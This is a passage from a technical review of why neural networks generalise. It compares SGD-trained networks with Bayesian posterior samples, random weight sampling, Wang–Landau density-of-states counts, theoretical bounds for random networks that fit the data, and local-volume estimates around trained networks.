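With squared error, the trained networks misclassified 1.88 per cent of the test images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61 per cent. The two sets of samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. For comparison, the average probability of a function that fits the training data is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

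However, 2.30 per cent of SGD runs ended at functions absent from the posterior samples, while only 0.04 per cent of the posterior samples were functions absent from the SGD runs. If the two distributions were identical, these percentages should be about equal for samples of equal size. So SGD must produce some functions considerably more often than the posterior does.

The 913 functions also provide fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. A few hard images caused most of the errors. Mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability was roughly a product of error rates for single images. Ten images that networks sometimes get wrong could produce 1,024 functions. If SGD and the posterior agreed on those ten error rates, they would automatically agree on all 1,024 probabilities.

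Still, two methods with similar accuracy don't always overlap this much. About a third of the SGD runs found functions that were missing from the NTK's samples, and functions missing from those samples also made up 22.5 per cent of the NNGP samples. Every function in the NTK's samples appeared in both of the other sets. The NTK gave an unusually large share of its probability to a single function with two errors.

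Actual training resembled the NNGP's posterior more closely than it resembled the NTK's version of gradient descent, which is awkward for the theory of wide networks. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the cause is the NTK's infinitely small learning rate. If so, the match between training and the posterior depends partly on the large, noisy steps of ordinary training, which the proofs for wide networks leave out.

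### Other tasks and optimisers

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar readings of the ionosphere. They report correlations between P_B and the optimiser's probabilities in all of them. The overlap in functions varied much more, as the squared-error results show:

| Task and optimiser | Average error, optimiser | Average error, posterior | Optimiser's probability on shared functions | Posterior probability on shared functions |
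|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Digits with 20% random labels, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

On the film reviews, the trained networks and the posterior samples had almost the same average error, but nearly half of the posterior probability was on functions that training never found. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the two methods favor the same functions. Part of the mismatch is due to small samples, since the comparison used only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior samples. On the ionosphere data, Adam found a narrower range of functions than posterior sampling did.

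These two tasks also had the largest corrections to their EP estimates. Mingard and colleagues justify the correction for tasks where the functions that the optimiser found hold nearly all of the posterior probability. According to the squared-error samples, those functions held only about half of it in these two tasks. The cross-entropy charts would not show such a gap, because they include only functions that the optimiser found and so leave out any that the posterior favours but training never reaches.

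Agreement improved with more training data. With 1,000 digits instead of 10,000, functions from the posterior samples covered only about 40 per cent of the runs of Adagrad, another variant of SGD. For a convolutional network trained on clothing images, the same function came up more than 99 per cent of the time under both SGD and the posterior. That match is excellent, but all other functions share less than 1 per cent of the probability, so the 2,000 training runs could provide little evidence about them.

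Changes to the architecture affected both training and the posterior. Adding max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, made the most accurate function more probable under both. This supports the view that architecture improves generalisation through the prior.

The posterior does not depend on the optimiser, so any difference between optimisers must come from training. On digits with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128, the average error was 1.02 per cent with RMSprop, 1.23 with Adadelta, 2.20 with Adam and 2.63 with Adagrad. Batch size mattered about as much. Adam's error was 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 and 2.67 per cent with batches of 512, though quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14 per cent. With squared error, by contrast, larger batches gave better results.

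Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. But a change of optimiser that cuts errors by more than half is a large improvement for someone using the network.

Training for longer brought Adam's distribution closer to the posterior. When Adam continued for 64 more passes after its first perfect fit, its error fell from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent and its probabilities scattered less around the posterior's. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the extra time brings the optimiser nearer to its long-run distribution.

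### Noisy labels

SGD and the posterior differed most when 20 per cent of the digit labels were randomised, this time with a test set of 50 images. With clean labels, the average error on these images was 2.64 per cent for SGD and 3.22 per cent for the posterior. With noisy labels, it rose to 13.4 per cent for SGD and 5.80 per cent for the posterior. Three quarters of the SGD runs ended at a function that never appeared among the posterior samples.

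Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a less lopsided posterior, in line with the basin argument. More than half of the possible labellings of 100 test images contain between 47 and 53 errors, while only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. Accurate functions can therefore hold most of the posterior probability only if each is vastly more probable than a typical inaccurate one. Noisy labels weaken this preference until inaccurate functions hold most of the probability because there are so many more of them.

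But this explanation does not fit all the results. If a huge number of inaccurate functions had dominated the posterior, its samples would have been inaccurate too, and 100,000 SGD runs could hardly have found the functions that hold 99.3 per cent of its probability. The posterior samples remained fairly accurate and concentrated, and only the trained networks spread out. SGD may have a bias towards functions that are rare in the posterior, or the infinitely wide network may be a poor substitute for the real one when training involves memorising random labels. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. Real training data often contain wrong labels too.

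### Is the prior the main source of bias?

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior over functions, rather than a special property of SGD, is the main reason neural networks generalise. The digit experiment supports a version of this. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data would have an average error of 50 per cent. The posterior's average error is 1.61 per cent, and SGD's is slightly higher. So the prior is enough to explain good performance on this task without an implicit bias of SGD.

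The prior is sufficient to explain why SGD finds simple functions, but it may not be the cause. SGD could have a separate bias toward simple functions that happens to produce the same result. Correlations between P_SGD and P_B cannot rule this out, because two methods biased toward simple functions will be correlated wherever each bias comes from.

Using infinitely wide networks is a smaller worry for the digit result. If SGD on a finite network matches the posterior of an infinite one, either both the width and the training method matter little, or their effects happen to cancel. On the seven-input network, Mingard and colleagues could also sample the finite network's own posterior directly. SGD's probabilities were again similar to the posterior's, although with cross-entropy loss SGD found the most likely function about twice as often as posterior sampling did.

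All the tasks had only two classes, and the test sets were tiny. A network that behaves strangely on one input in 10,000 would look normal on 100 random test images about 99% of the time.

Counting training runs cannot measure how likely SGD is to find a rare function. Suppose that a function has a posterior probability of 10⁻¹² and that SGD finds it with a probability of 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times as often. A million training runs would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing it once. Mingard and colleagues used EP to estimate posterior probabilities for functions with 0 to 100 errors, and these fell roughly exponentially as the errors increased. They write that they can only conjecture that the probabilities under SGD do the same.

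### Changing the prior

A stronger test is to change the prior and see whether the trained networks change with it. This is difficult with ReLU units, the standard kind that output zero for any negative input, because the spread of the random weights hardly affects the network's prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. In a deep tanh network with large random weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This "chaotic" regime makes complex functions more common.

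One experiment used a ten-layer tanh network for the seven-input task, trained on 64 of the 128 inputs from 1,000 random starts for each target. With a weight spread of 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. With a spread of 8, training typically found functions more complex than the target, and the error on simple targets was much higher.

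The difference arises because complex functions are extremely numerous, which can outweigh a strong preference for simple ones. Even with a spread of 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But about 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), so complexity 100 gets 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times, as much probability as complexity 50.

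Mingard, Rees and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks from the prior:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions with complexity K, and ε_K is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity. The second factor is the chance that such a function fits m random training examples. A function that is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs has a 27 per cent chance of fitting all of 64 examples, and one that is wrong on 10 per cent has about a 0.1 per cent chance. The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks for both priors, three targets and several training set sizes.

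This makes it unlikely that SGD has a simplicity bias strong enough to work from any starting point. It is less decisive about posterior sampling, partly because it compares levels of complexity, each of which covers a vast number of functions. Another reason is that the spread of the weights determines both the prior and where training starts. A run that starts from a complicated function may end at a complicated one because training changes little beyond what it must to fit the data, and that would happen whether or not SGD samples from the posterior.

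In larger networks for digits and CIFAR-10, wider random weights and more layers also led to worse generalisation, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues could not calculate the likelihoods there. They offer the prior as an explanation for why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why some generalise better than others. Their view of the most capable systems shifted somewhat between the preprint and the published version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* In the 2023 preprint, they attributed much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 to biases well beyond simplicity. In the published version, they write that these biases probably come from the optimiser, and that SGD probably enables networks to learn features.

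### Transformers

These counting experiments did not include transformers, the architecture behind GPT-4 and other large language models. The strength of the simplicity bias varies between architectures. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links it mainly to the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) cites evidence that transformers tend to learn simpler functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, and argues that transformers can fail to learn from noisy inputs.

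Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, examined which functions random transformers compute. Their measure is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped. Three functions on strings of N bits show how it works:

- PARITY asks whether the number of ones is even. Any flip changes the answer, so every string has sensitivity N.
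- MAJORITY asks whether there are more ones than zeros. A single flip matters only when the count is nearly even, so a vast number of strings have sensitivity zero.
- FIRST copies the first bit. Only a flip of that bit matters, so every string has sensitivity 1.

They proved that for long enough inputs, a random transformer almost surely has many strings of low sensitivity. Functions with too few strings of sensitivity zero, including PARITY and FIRST, have exactly zero volume. FIRST is about as simple as a function can be, so this prior does not favour simple functions in every sense of "simple".

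Training seems to follow the prior in these experiments. Transformers reliably learned MAJORITY, whereas earlier work had found that they fail to learn PARITY, and the skew towards low sensitivity persisted after training. But Kövér and colleagues did not compare how often training and random weights produce each function. The path of training could also explain the failure on PARITY equally well. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes theoretical work on SGD in two-layer networks, which found that parity is hard because it does not break down into simpler patterns that the network could learn first. FIRST might better separate the effect of the prior from that of the training path, because its volume is zero for long inputs, yet its output depends on a single bit that gradient descent could pick up directly.

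## Drawing random weights until they fit the data

For image classifiers, the counting experiments had to compare finite trained networks with the posterior of an infinitely wide one. Guess and check avoids this mismatch by drawing random weights for the finite network itself until a draw fits the training set. It uses no gradients, so if the resulting networks classify new images as well as trained ones do, good generalisation doesn't depend on anything special about SGD. That result would be expected under the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks that generalise well fill most of the volume of weight space that fits the data.

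### Exact samples at an exponential price

Guess and check ends at the weights w on try t if the first t − 1 draws fail and the next draw is w. A draw fits with probability P(S), so adding up over all t gives

p(w) I(w fits S) × [1 + (1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(S))² + …] = p(w) I(w fits S) / P(S)

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule with the 0-1 likelihood, so guess and check draws exact posterior samples for a network of any size. It needs 1/P(S) tries per sample on average.

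Guess and check takes too many tries to work on large training sets. P(S) is the chance that a random network gets the first example right, times the chance that it gets the second right given the first, and so on. If each new example rules out half of the remaining networks, as it would for completely random yes-or-no functions, 16 examples take about 65,000 tries and 32 take about 4.3 billion. Real networks can need fewer tries, because a simple function that is right on some images tends to be right on similar ones. The earlier estimate of 10⁻⁶²⁰ for 10,000 digits implies an average chance of 0.87 per image instead of 0.5. Fitting them would still take about 10⁶²⁰ tries, so experiments with guess and check use a few dozen examples at most.

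### Sixteen digits

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, 2023) trained networks with several gradient-free methods, including guess and check. On small training sets, these methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. They also compared networks with similar training loss, corrected for the size of the weights, and found that random and SGD-trained networks had similar test accuracy. They concluded that the architecture accounts for most of the generalisation and SGD's implicit bias is secondary.

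Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement between the two methods to the starting weights. Their main example uses LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 from the MNIST collection. For each method, they gathered 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly. With starting weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD scored 83.6 per cent on test images and guess and check scored 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, SGD's score rose to 96.3 per cent, while the score for guess and check stayed about the same.

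Because the network uses ReLU units, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles its outputs but doesn't change which class has the larger output. The scale of the random weights therefore has no effect on the prior over functions, but it has a large effect on SGD. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss is already close to zero as soon as the network gets all 16 images right. The gradient nearly vanishes, and SGD almost stops, with some images still close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the training images for many more passes.

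Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks looked no different from those that SGD finds from ordinary starting weights. A process whose long-run distribution is the posterior would have left a group of posterior samples statistically unchanged, so SGD does not sample from the 0-1 posterior on this task. The networks it tends to find must occupy a small part of the volume that fits the data.

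The softmax posterior might be closer to SGD, since it gives more weight to networks that are confident in correct answers. With two classes, a network that fits the data gives each correct label a probability between one half and one. On 16 images, the softmax likelihoods of two such networks can therefore differ by a factor of up to 65,536, so the softmax posterior could shift considerably towards confident networks. Guess and check does not measure that shift. Training beyond the first perfect fit can also bring an optimizer closer to the posterior, as it did for Adam in the counting experiments with 10,000 digits.

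### How to compare losses

The two teams disagree about more than starting weights. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar losses, but anyone can shrink the loss of a ReLU network that fits its data by multiplying its weights by ten. A fair comparison needs a measure that ignores such rescaling. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs for an image x. The teams divide it by different quantities before they compute the loss:

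- Chiang and colleagues divide by the product of the layers' sizes, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
- Peleg and Hein divide by the steepest slope of g that they find at any training or test image. The result approximates a lower limit on how far x lies from the class boundary, a distance called the margin.

The choice matters when networks differ in width. A layer that passes k signals through unchanged never stretches its input, but its size is √k, which is 2 for four signals and 8 for 64. Dividing by size therefore makes a wider network look less confident even when its margins are the same. Comparing networks at the same corrected loss then holds the wider ones to a stricter standard, which could make them look better.

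That fits what Peleg and Hein found. At a fixed loss, wider random networks were more accurate under the correction of Chiang and colleagues but less accurate under the correction by slope. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction.

Matching networks on loss is a doubtful way to test whether SGD samples from the posterior. A posterior sample is drawn from all the networks that fit the data, including those with thin margins. If SGD favours wide margins, comparing only networks with equal margins hides that bias. Margins also don't fully explain the difference in accuracy. After a single pass through the data, properly initialised SGD networks had losses similar to those of random networks, and they were still more accurate at equal loss.

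### Wider networks and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the architecture, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as 0 and 7 from MNIST or birds and ships from CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images.

As networks became wider, SGD's test accuracy clearly improved, but the accuracy of random networks that fit the data hardly changed. The probability that random weights fit the data did not change either. The benefit of width on these tasks must therefore come from training. This directly contradicts the hypothesis that SGD samples from the posterior, since those random networks are posterior samples.

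Depth had the opposite pattern. Random networks always did worse as Peleg and Hein added layers, and networks trained with SGD either did worse too or stayed level. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images. Since depth affected trained and random networks in largely the same way, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts in general, because deep networks do very well with enough data. They suspect that deep random networks would too, but guess and check can't be used on training sets that large.

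When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest networks on 400 images instead of a few dozen, the networks still fitted every image and generalised much better. So narrow networks do have weights that generalise well, but SGD doesn't find them from a small training set.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Guess and check wastes nearly all its draws on networks that don't fit the data. Physicists face a similar problem when they try to count the very rare states of a material. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network with only 100 weights, each either −1 or 1. It has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

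They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which Wang and Landau introduced in 2001, to count networks by training error. To study generalisation, one also has to keep track of test accuracy. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm keeps a running guess at g, initially 1 for every pair (A, Q), and a tally of how often it has visited each pair. Starting from some setting of the weights, it repeats these steps:

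1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise go back to the old weights.
3. Multiply the guess for the current pair by a factor f, initially about 2.718, and add one to its tally.
4. Once every pair has at least, say, 80 per cent of the average number of visits, replace f by its square root and clear the tally.

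The run ends when f is extremely close to 1.

To see why this works, suppose that 1,008 of a network's 1,024 settings belong to pair X and the other 16 to pair Y. A blind walk would spend 98 per cent of its time in X. But here each visit to X raises the guess for X, which makes later moves into X less likely. The walk spends time in each pair in proportion to the pair's true count divided by its guess. Visits therefore even out only when the guess for X is 63 times the guess for Y, which is the true ratio of 1,008 to 16. Shrinking the factor f then refines the guesses.

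Unlike guess and check, the walk can approach a perfect fit gradually, because it spends as much time among rare, accurate networks as among common, inaccurate ones. The curve of g at perfect training accuracy is the part of the result that matters for the volume hypothesis. If that curve peaks sharply at some test accuracy, nearly all random networks that fit the data have about that test accuracy.

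### Cases where random networks win

The first study to apply this approach to generalisation found that trained networks had lower test accuracy than the average of all networks with the same training loss, weighted by volume. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used 20 black and 20 red dots along the two arms of a spiral. The network had to predict a dot's colour from its position. It had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, giving 116 to 258 weights. The volume-weighted average accuracy was 83 to 87 per cent, while networks trained with Adam to the same loss scored 71 to 78 per cent. Extending training from 2,000 to 5,000 passes narrowed the gap by one to three points.

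*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four tasks with a related method from molecular simulation. Physicists call the logarithm of a volume "entropy". The "high-entropy advantage" is that the networks with the most volume at low training loss generally did better on test data than those SGD found. The journal version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one of the four tasks, it disappears when the network is wide enough.

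The comparisons behind these results differ from Peleg and Hein's, which may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. Guess and check accepts any network that gets every training label right, however narrowly. Zhang and Yang's team sorted networks by training loss, and Zhang also confined every weight to a fixed range. Within such a range, a network can't lower its loss just by increasing its weights, so most of the networks with very low loss probably separate the classes by a wide margin. The volume average would then already favor wide margins, whereas in Peleg and Hein's experiments that preference has to come from SGD.

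### More training data

Pakman and colleagues propose a different explanation, the size of the training set. Earlier guess-and-check experiments used at most 32 images, whereas they think Yang and colleagues had plenty of data. They therefore used the Wang–Landau algorithm on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs.

Every weight in Pakman and colleagues' networks was −1 or 1. The base network had one convolutional layer, 64 hidden units and 75,958 weights. A "deeper" version had a second convolutional layer, and a "wider" one had 128 hidden units. Each proposed change flipped between three and nine weights and required retesting the network on all 10,000 test images. To save time, they ran several walkers at once, each on its own range of accuracies, and let walkers with overlapping ranges swap networks. The longest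 run still took 645 hours.

For comparison, they trained the same networks by gradient descent, using either small batches (SGD) or the full training set at each step. The table shows how many percentage points higher the trained networks' accuracy was than the most common accuracy among random networks that fit the data.

| Images and network | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 | Full batch, 30 images | Full batch, 300 | Full batch, 600 |
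|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Every lead was much smaller at 600 images than at 30, but most of the drop came before 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. The smallest lead at 600 images was still 5.4 points.

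Some of the shrinkage also comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. When both methods make fewer errors, that gap tends to fall even if one method still makes twice as many errors as the other. For the base network on MNIST, random networks had an error rate of 71.5 per cent with 30 images, and full-batch training had 41.3 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 images the rates were 25.0 and 11.5 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. Measured by this ratio, the advantage of full-batch training grew for all three networks on MNIST but shrank on Fashion-MNIST.

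With 600 images, the base network trained by SGD on MNIST averaged 88.5 per cent with full batches and 81.7 per cent with small ones, and the small-batch runs varied much more. Part of the apparent convergence in that case may therefore arise because the training method works poorly with two-valued weights. Poor starting weights had similarly made the random networks look better by comparison in the work of Chiang and colleagues.

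The number of training examples alone doesn't reconcile the earlier studies either. Zhang's random networks beat trained ones with only 40 training points, while Pakman and colleagues still found a clear lead for trained networks with 600 images. But Zhang's networks had at most 258 weights, so they had at least 0.15 training points per weight. The base network of Pakman and colleagues had fewer than 0.01 images per weight, even with 600 images. The results may differ because of the amount of data relative to network size, or because of the way each study sorted its networks.

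A smaller lead in accuracy also doesn't mean that trained networks are less rare by volume. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak of the curve gets sharper as the training set grows. The effect can be illustrated with a bell-shaped curve and made-up widths. If SGD leads by 20 points and the standard deviation is 4 points, the density at SGD's accuracy is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of the density at the peak. If the lead falls to 8 points but the standard deviation falls to 1 point, the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁴. The measured curves span only ten percentage points of test accuracy, and with 30 images, every average for trained networks lies outside that range. The curves fall steeply on both sides of the peak, but they don't show how much volume the typical trained network has.

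### Why random networks can generalise

Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, random networks that fit their training data generalise. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a small "teacher" network produced the labels without error. Let p be the probability that random weights for a larger "student" network compute exactly the teacher's function. Because that function always fits the training data, guess and check needs at most about 1/p tries on average.

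Now imagine listing 1/p random functions before anyone collects the data. A function with an error rate above ε gets N random examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). The chance that any bad function on the list fits is thus at most e^(−εN)/p. This is tiny once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The full theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ when

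N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

Everything then depends on p, and p can be surprisingly large because networks have so much redundancy. Suppose that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and that the student has a single hidden layer, with no bias terms. For the student to copy the teacher, a few of its hidden units must match the teacher's, and the others must have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. With d₀ inputs, w teacher units and W student units, this gives

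ln(1/p) ≤ (d₀w + W) ln Q

With 100 inputs, 5 teacher units, 1,000 student units and 4 possible values per weight, the theorem requires about 42,000 examples to guarantee an error below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A standard bound that counts all 101,000 of the student's weights would require 2.8 million.

Random sampling favours simple functions because more weight settings compute them. A search for the most probable weights would not have this benefit. Under a uniform prior, all settings that fit the data are equally probable, so their probabilities give no basis for choosing one that computes a simple function.

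Nobody knows how small the teachers are for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the error of ResNet18, a standard image classifier that gets about 30 per cent of the large ImageNet collection wrong. For their bound to explain that error, there would have to be a teacher one-eighth as wide, with about 241,000 weights. They note that ordinary training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

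### Continuous weights

The argument above needs weights with a limited set of values, because continuous random weights have no chance of copying the teacher exactly. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed this restriction for deep ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from those that lie in a fixed range and fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. If some network of width w and depth d computes the target function closely enough, the random network's error rate is, with high probability, at most of the order of

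wdWD / n

up to logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The formula comes from counting the weights that must be constrained. The large network can reproduce the small one if w units in each layer carry out the small network's computation and the others have negative biases, so that they output zero. The weights leading out of the units that output zero don't matter, so of the about W² weights in each layer, only the wW leading out of the working units need to stay within narrow intervals. Over D layers, that makes wWD weights. Small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with d, and the logarithm of their length contributes the remaining factor d.

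With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 200,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. Doubling the training set halves the bound, and doubling the large network's width doubles the bound.

Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong, but that guarantee is much weaker. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate is roughly the width W times that fraction. With a width of 1,000 and 1 per cent of labels wrong, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For classification, they extend their results to random networks that fit the data and are also weighted in proportion to a cross-entropy likelihood, so the theory applies beyond the 0-1 posterior.

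### A case where random sampling provably fails

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues proved in 2025 that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorisation, where a "network" is a product of matrices and the task is to recover a whole matrix from partial information, such as a few of its entries. This is possible only if the matrix has some simple structure, such as rows that are all multiples of one another. They showed that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices in the product get wider, but better as more matrices are multiplied.

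A rough calculation suggests why. With two factors, each entry of the product is a sum of random terms, one for each unit of width. As the width grows, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so the known entries can't be used to predict the missing ones. But a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, so its rows are nearly multiples of one another, as the task requires.

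Width and depth thus have no consistent effect on random networks:

| Work | Setting | Wider random networks | Deeper random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
| Zhang | 40 points on a spiral | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, 30 to 600 images | Usually better | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

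Madhow and Wang's bound gets worse as networks get wider or deeper, but it is only an upper limit, so actual networks can improve while the bound rises.

### What the theorems leave open about SGD

A proof that random networks that fit the data generalise shows that SGD doesn't need a special bias to generalise on such tasks, though it may still have one. Suppose that badly generalising functions hold one millionth of the posterior. If SGD finds them 100,000 times as often as posterior sampling would, they turn up in a tenth of all runs. The theorems put no limit on that factor, because they don't deal with gradients. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that an algorithm that generalises badly would have to find these rare functions often, and they leave open when practical algorithms do so.

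SGD can find networks that belong to a small set. The LeNets with 96 per cent accuracy were rare among the random networks that fitted the same 16 digits, yet SGD found such networks routinely. SGD's bias was helpful in that experiment, but we can't predict from the volume argument alone whether the bias will help or harm.

Any function with an error below ε also counts as a success in the theorems, whether its errors are scattered or all fall on one kind of input. Random sampling could therefore mostly produce one sort of function and SGD another without contradicting the proofs. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest studying random networks that fit the data and share the known biases of SGD, which in some settings include a bias toward wide margins.

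## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and check works only for tiny training sets, and the Wang–Landau walk is too slow for large networks. For these, researchers instead start from a trained network, change its weights in random directions, and measure how far they can go before its behaviour changes. If the volume hypothesis is right, the region around a trained network should be large compared with the regions around networks that fit the data equally well but that training does not find.

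### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, called the anchor, and set a threshold on a cost function that measures how much a changed network differs from the anchor or how badly it performs. The neighbourhood consists of all the weights that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without the cost crossing the threshold. The local volume is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall in that neighbourhood. They use a probability because ordinary volume would often be infinite. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the network's outputs on those images.

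The cost can be the training loss, but Scherlis and Belrose mainly use the KL divergence, which measures how far the changed network's output probabilities are from the anchor's. Every network in a neighbourhood defined this way behaves like the anchor on the inputs used, including where the anchor makes mistakes. The measured volume is therefore closer to the prior probability of one function, counting only one region of weight space, than to the volume of all networks that fit the data.

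The estimator relies on the fact that a ball of radius r in n dimensions has a volume proportional to rⁿ. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction from the anchor.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the cost reaches the threshold.
3. Average rⁿ over many directions and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1. (For volume under the starting distribution, an integral along each line replaces rⁿ.)

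The estimate is right on average but almost always far too small. For example, a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the others has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary, which is about √2 units in nearly every direction. The estimate is therefore about 10¹⁵⁰ times the ball's volume, which is 850 orders of magnitude too low, because most of the ellipsoid's volume lies in directions so rare that no practical sample would include one.

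The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so the estimate is a very safe lower bound, and any change to the method that raises it is an improvement. Scherlis and Belrose raised it by using Adam's running record of squared gradients to sample flat directions more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They still don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. A network with a higher lower bound doesn't necessarily have a larger volume, so ranking two networks requires assuming that both estimates fall short by similar amounts.

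### Networks trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the normal training images but did worse on new ones. Its estimated local volume was smaller, with or without the improved sampling of directions. The difference appeared even when they computed the cost function only on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, scheming or other hidden behaviour.

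But volume seems to fall as a network learns more, whether what it learns is useful or not, so a small volume is not simply a sign of bad generalisation. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the normal one, because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Volume also shrank throughout the training of Pythia 31M, a small language model. By the end, random starting weights had an estimated chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 of landing in the trained model's neighbourhood.

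### Basins shrink as data grow

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025) separated these two effects by adding correctly labelled data instead of poison. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset, then measured every network's basin on the same small fraction. A basin here is the region around a network that can be reached in a straight line while the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. They estimated each basin's volume using 500 random directions.

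On handwritten digits, networks trained on 60 images had the largest basins in the loss landscape of those 60 images. Networks trained on all 60,000 images also fitted those 60, but their basins were much smaller. Their test accuracy was 97.7 per cent, against 67.5 per cent for the networks trained on 60. So even a tiny dataset's loss landscape contains weights that generalise well, but they occupy little volume, and training on that dataset doesn't reach them.

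More data make almost every basin smaller, but the basins of networks that haven't seen the new data shrink fastest and often vanish. On image tasks, the largest distance that Fan and colleagues could move from a trained network followed a power law in the number of training examples D:

r_max ∝ D^α

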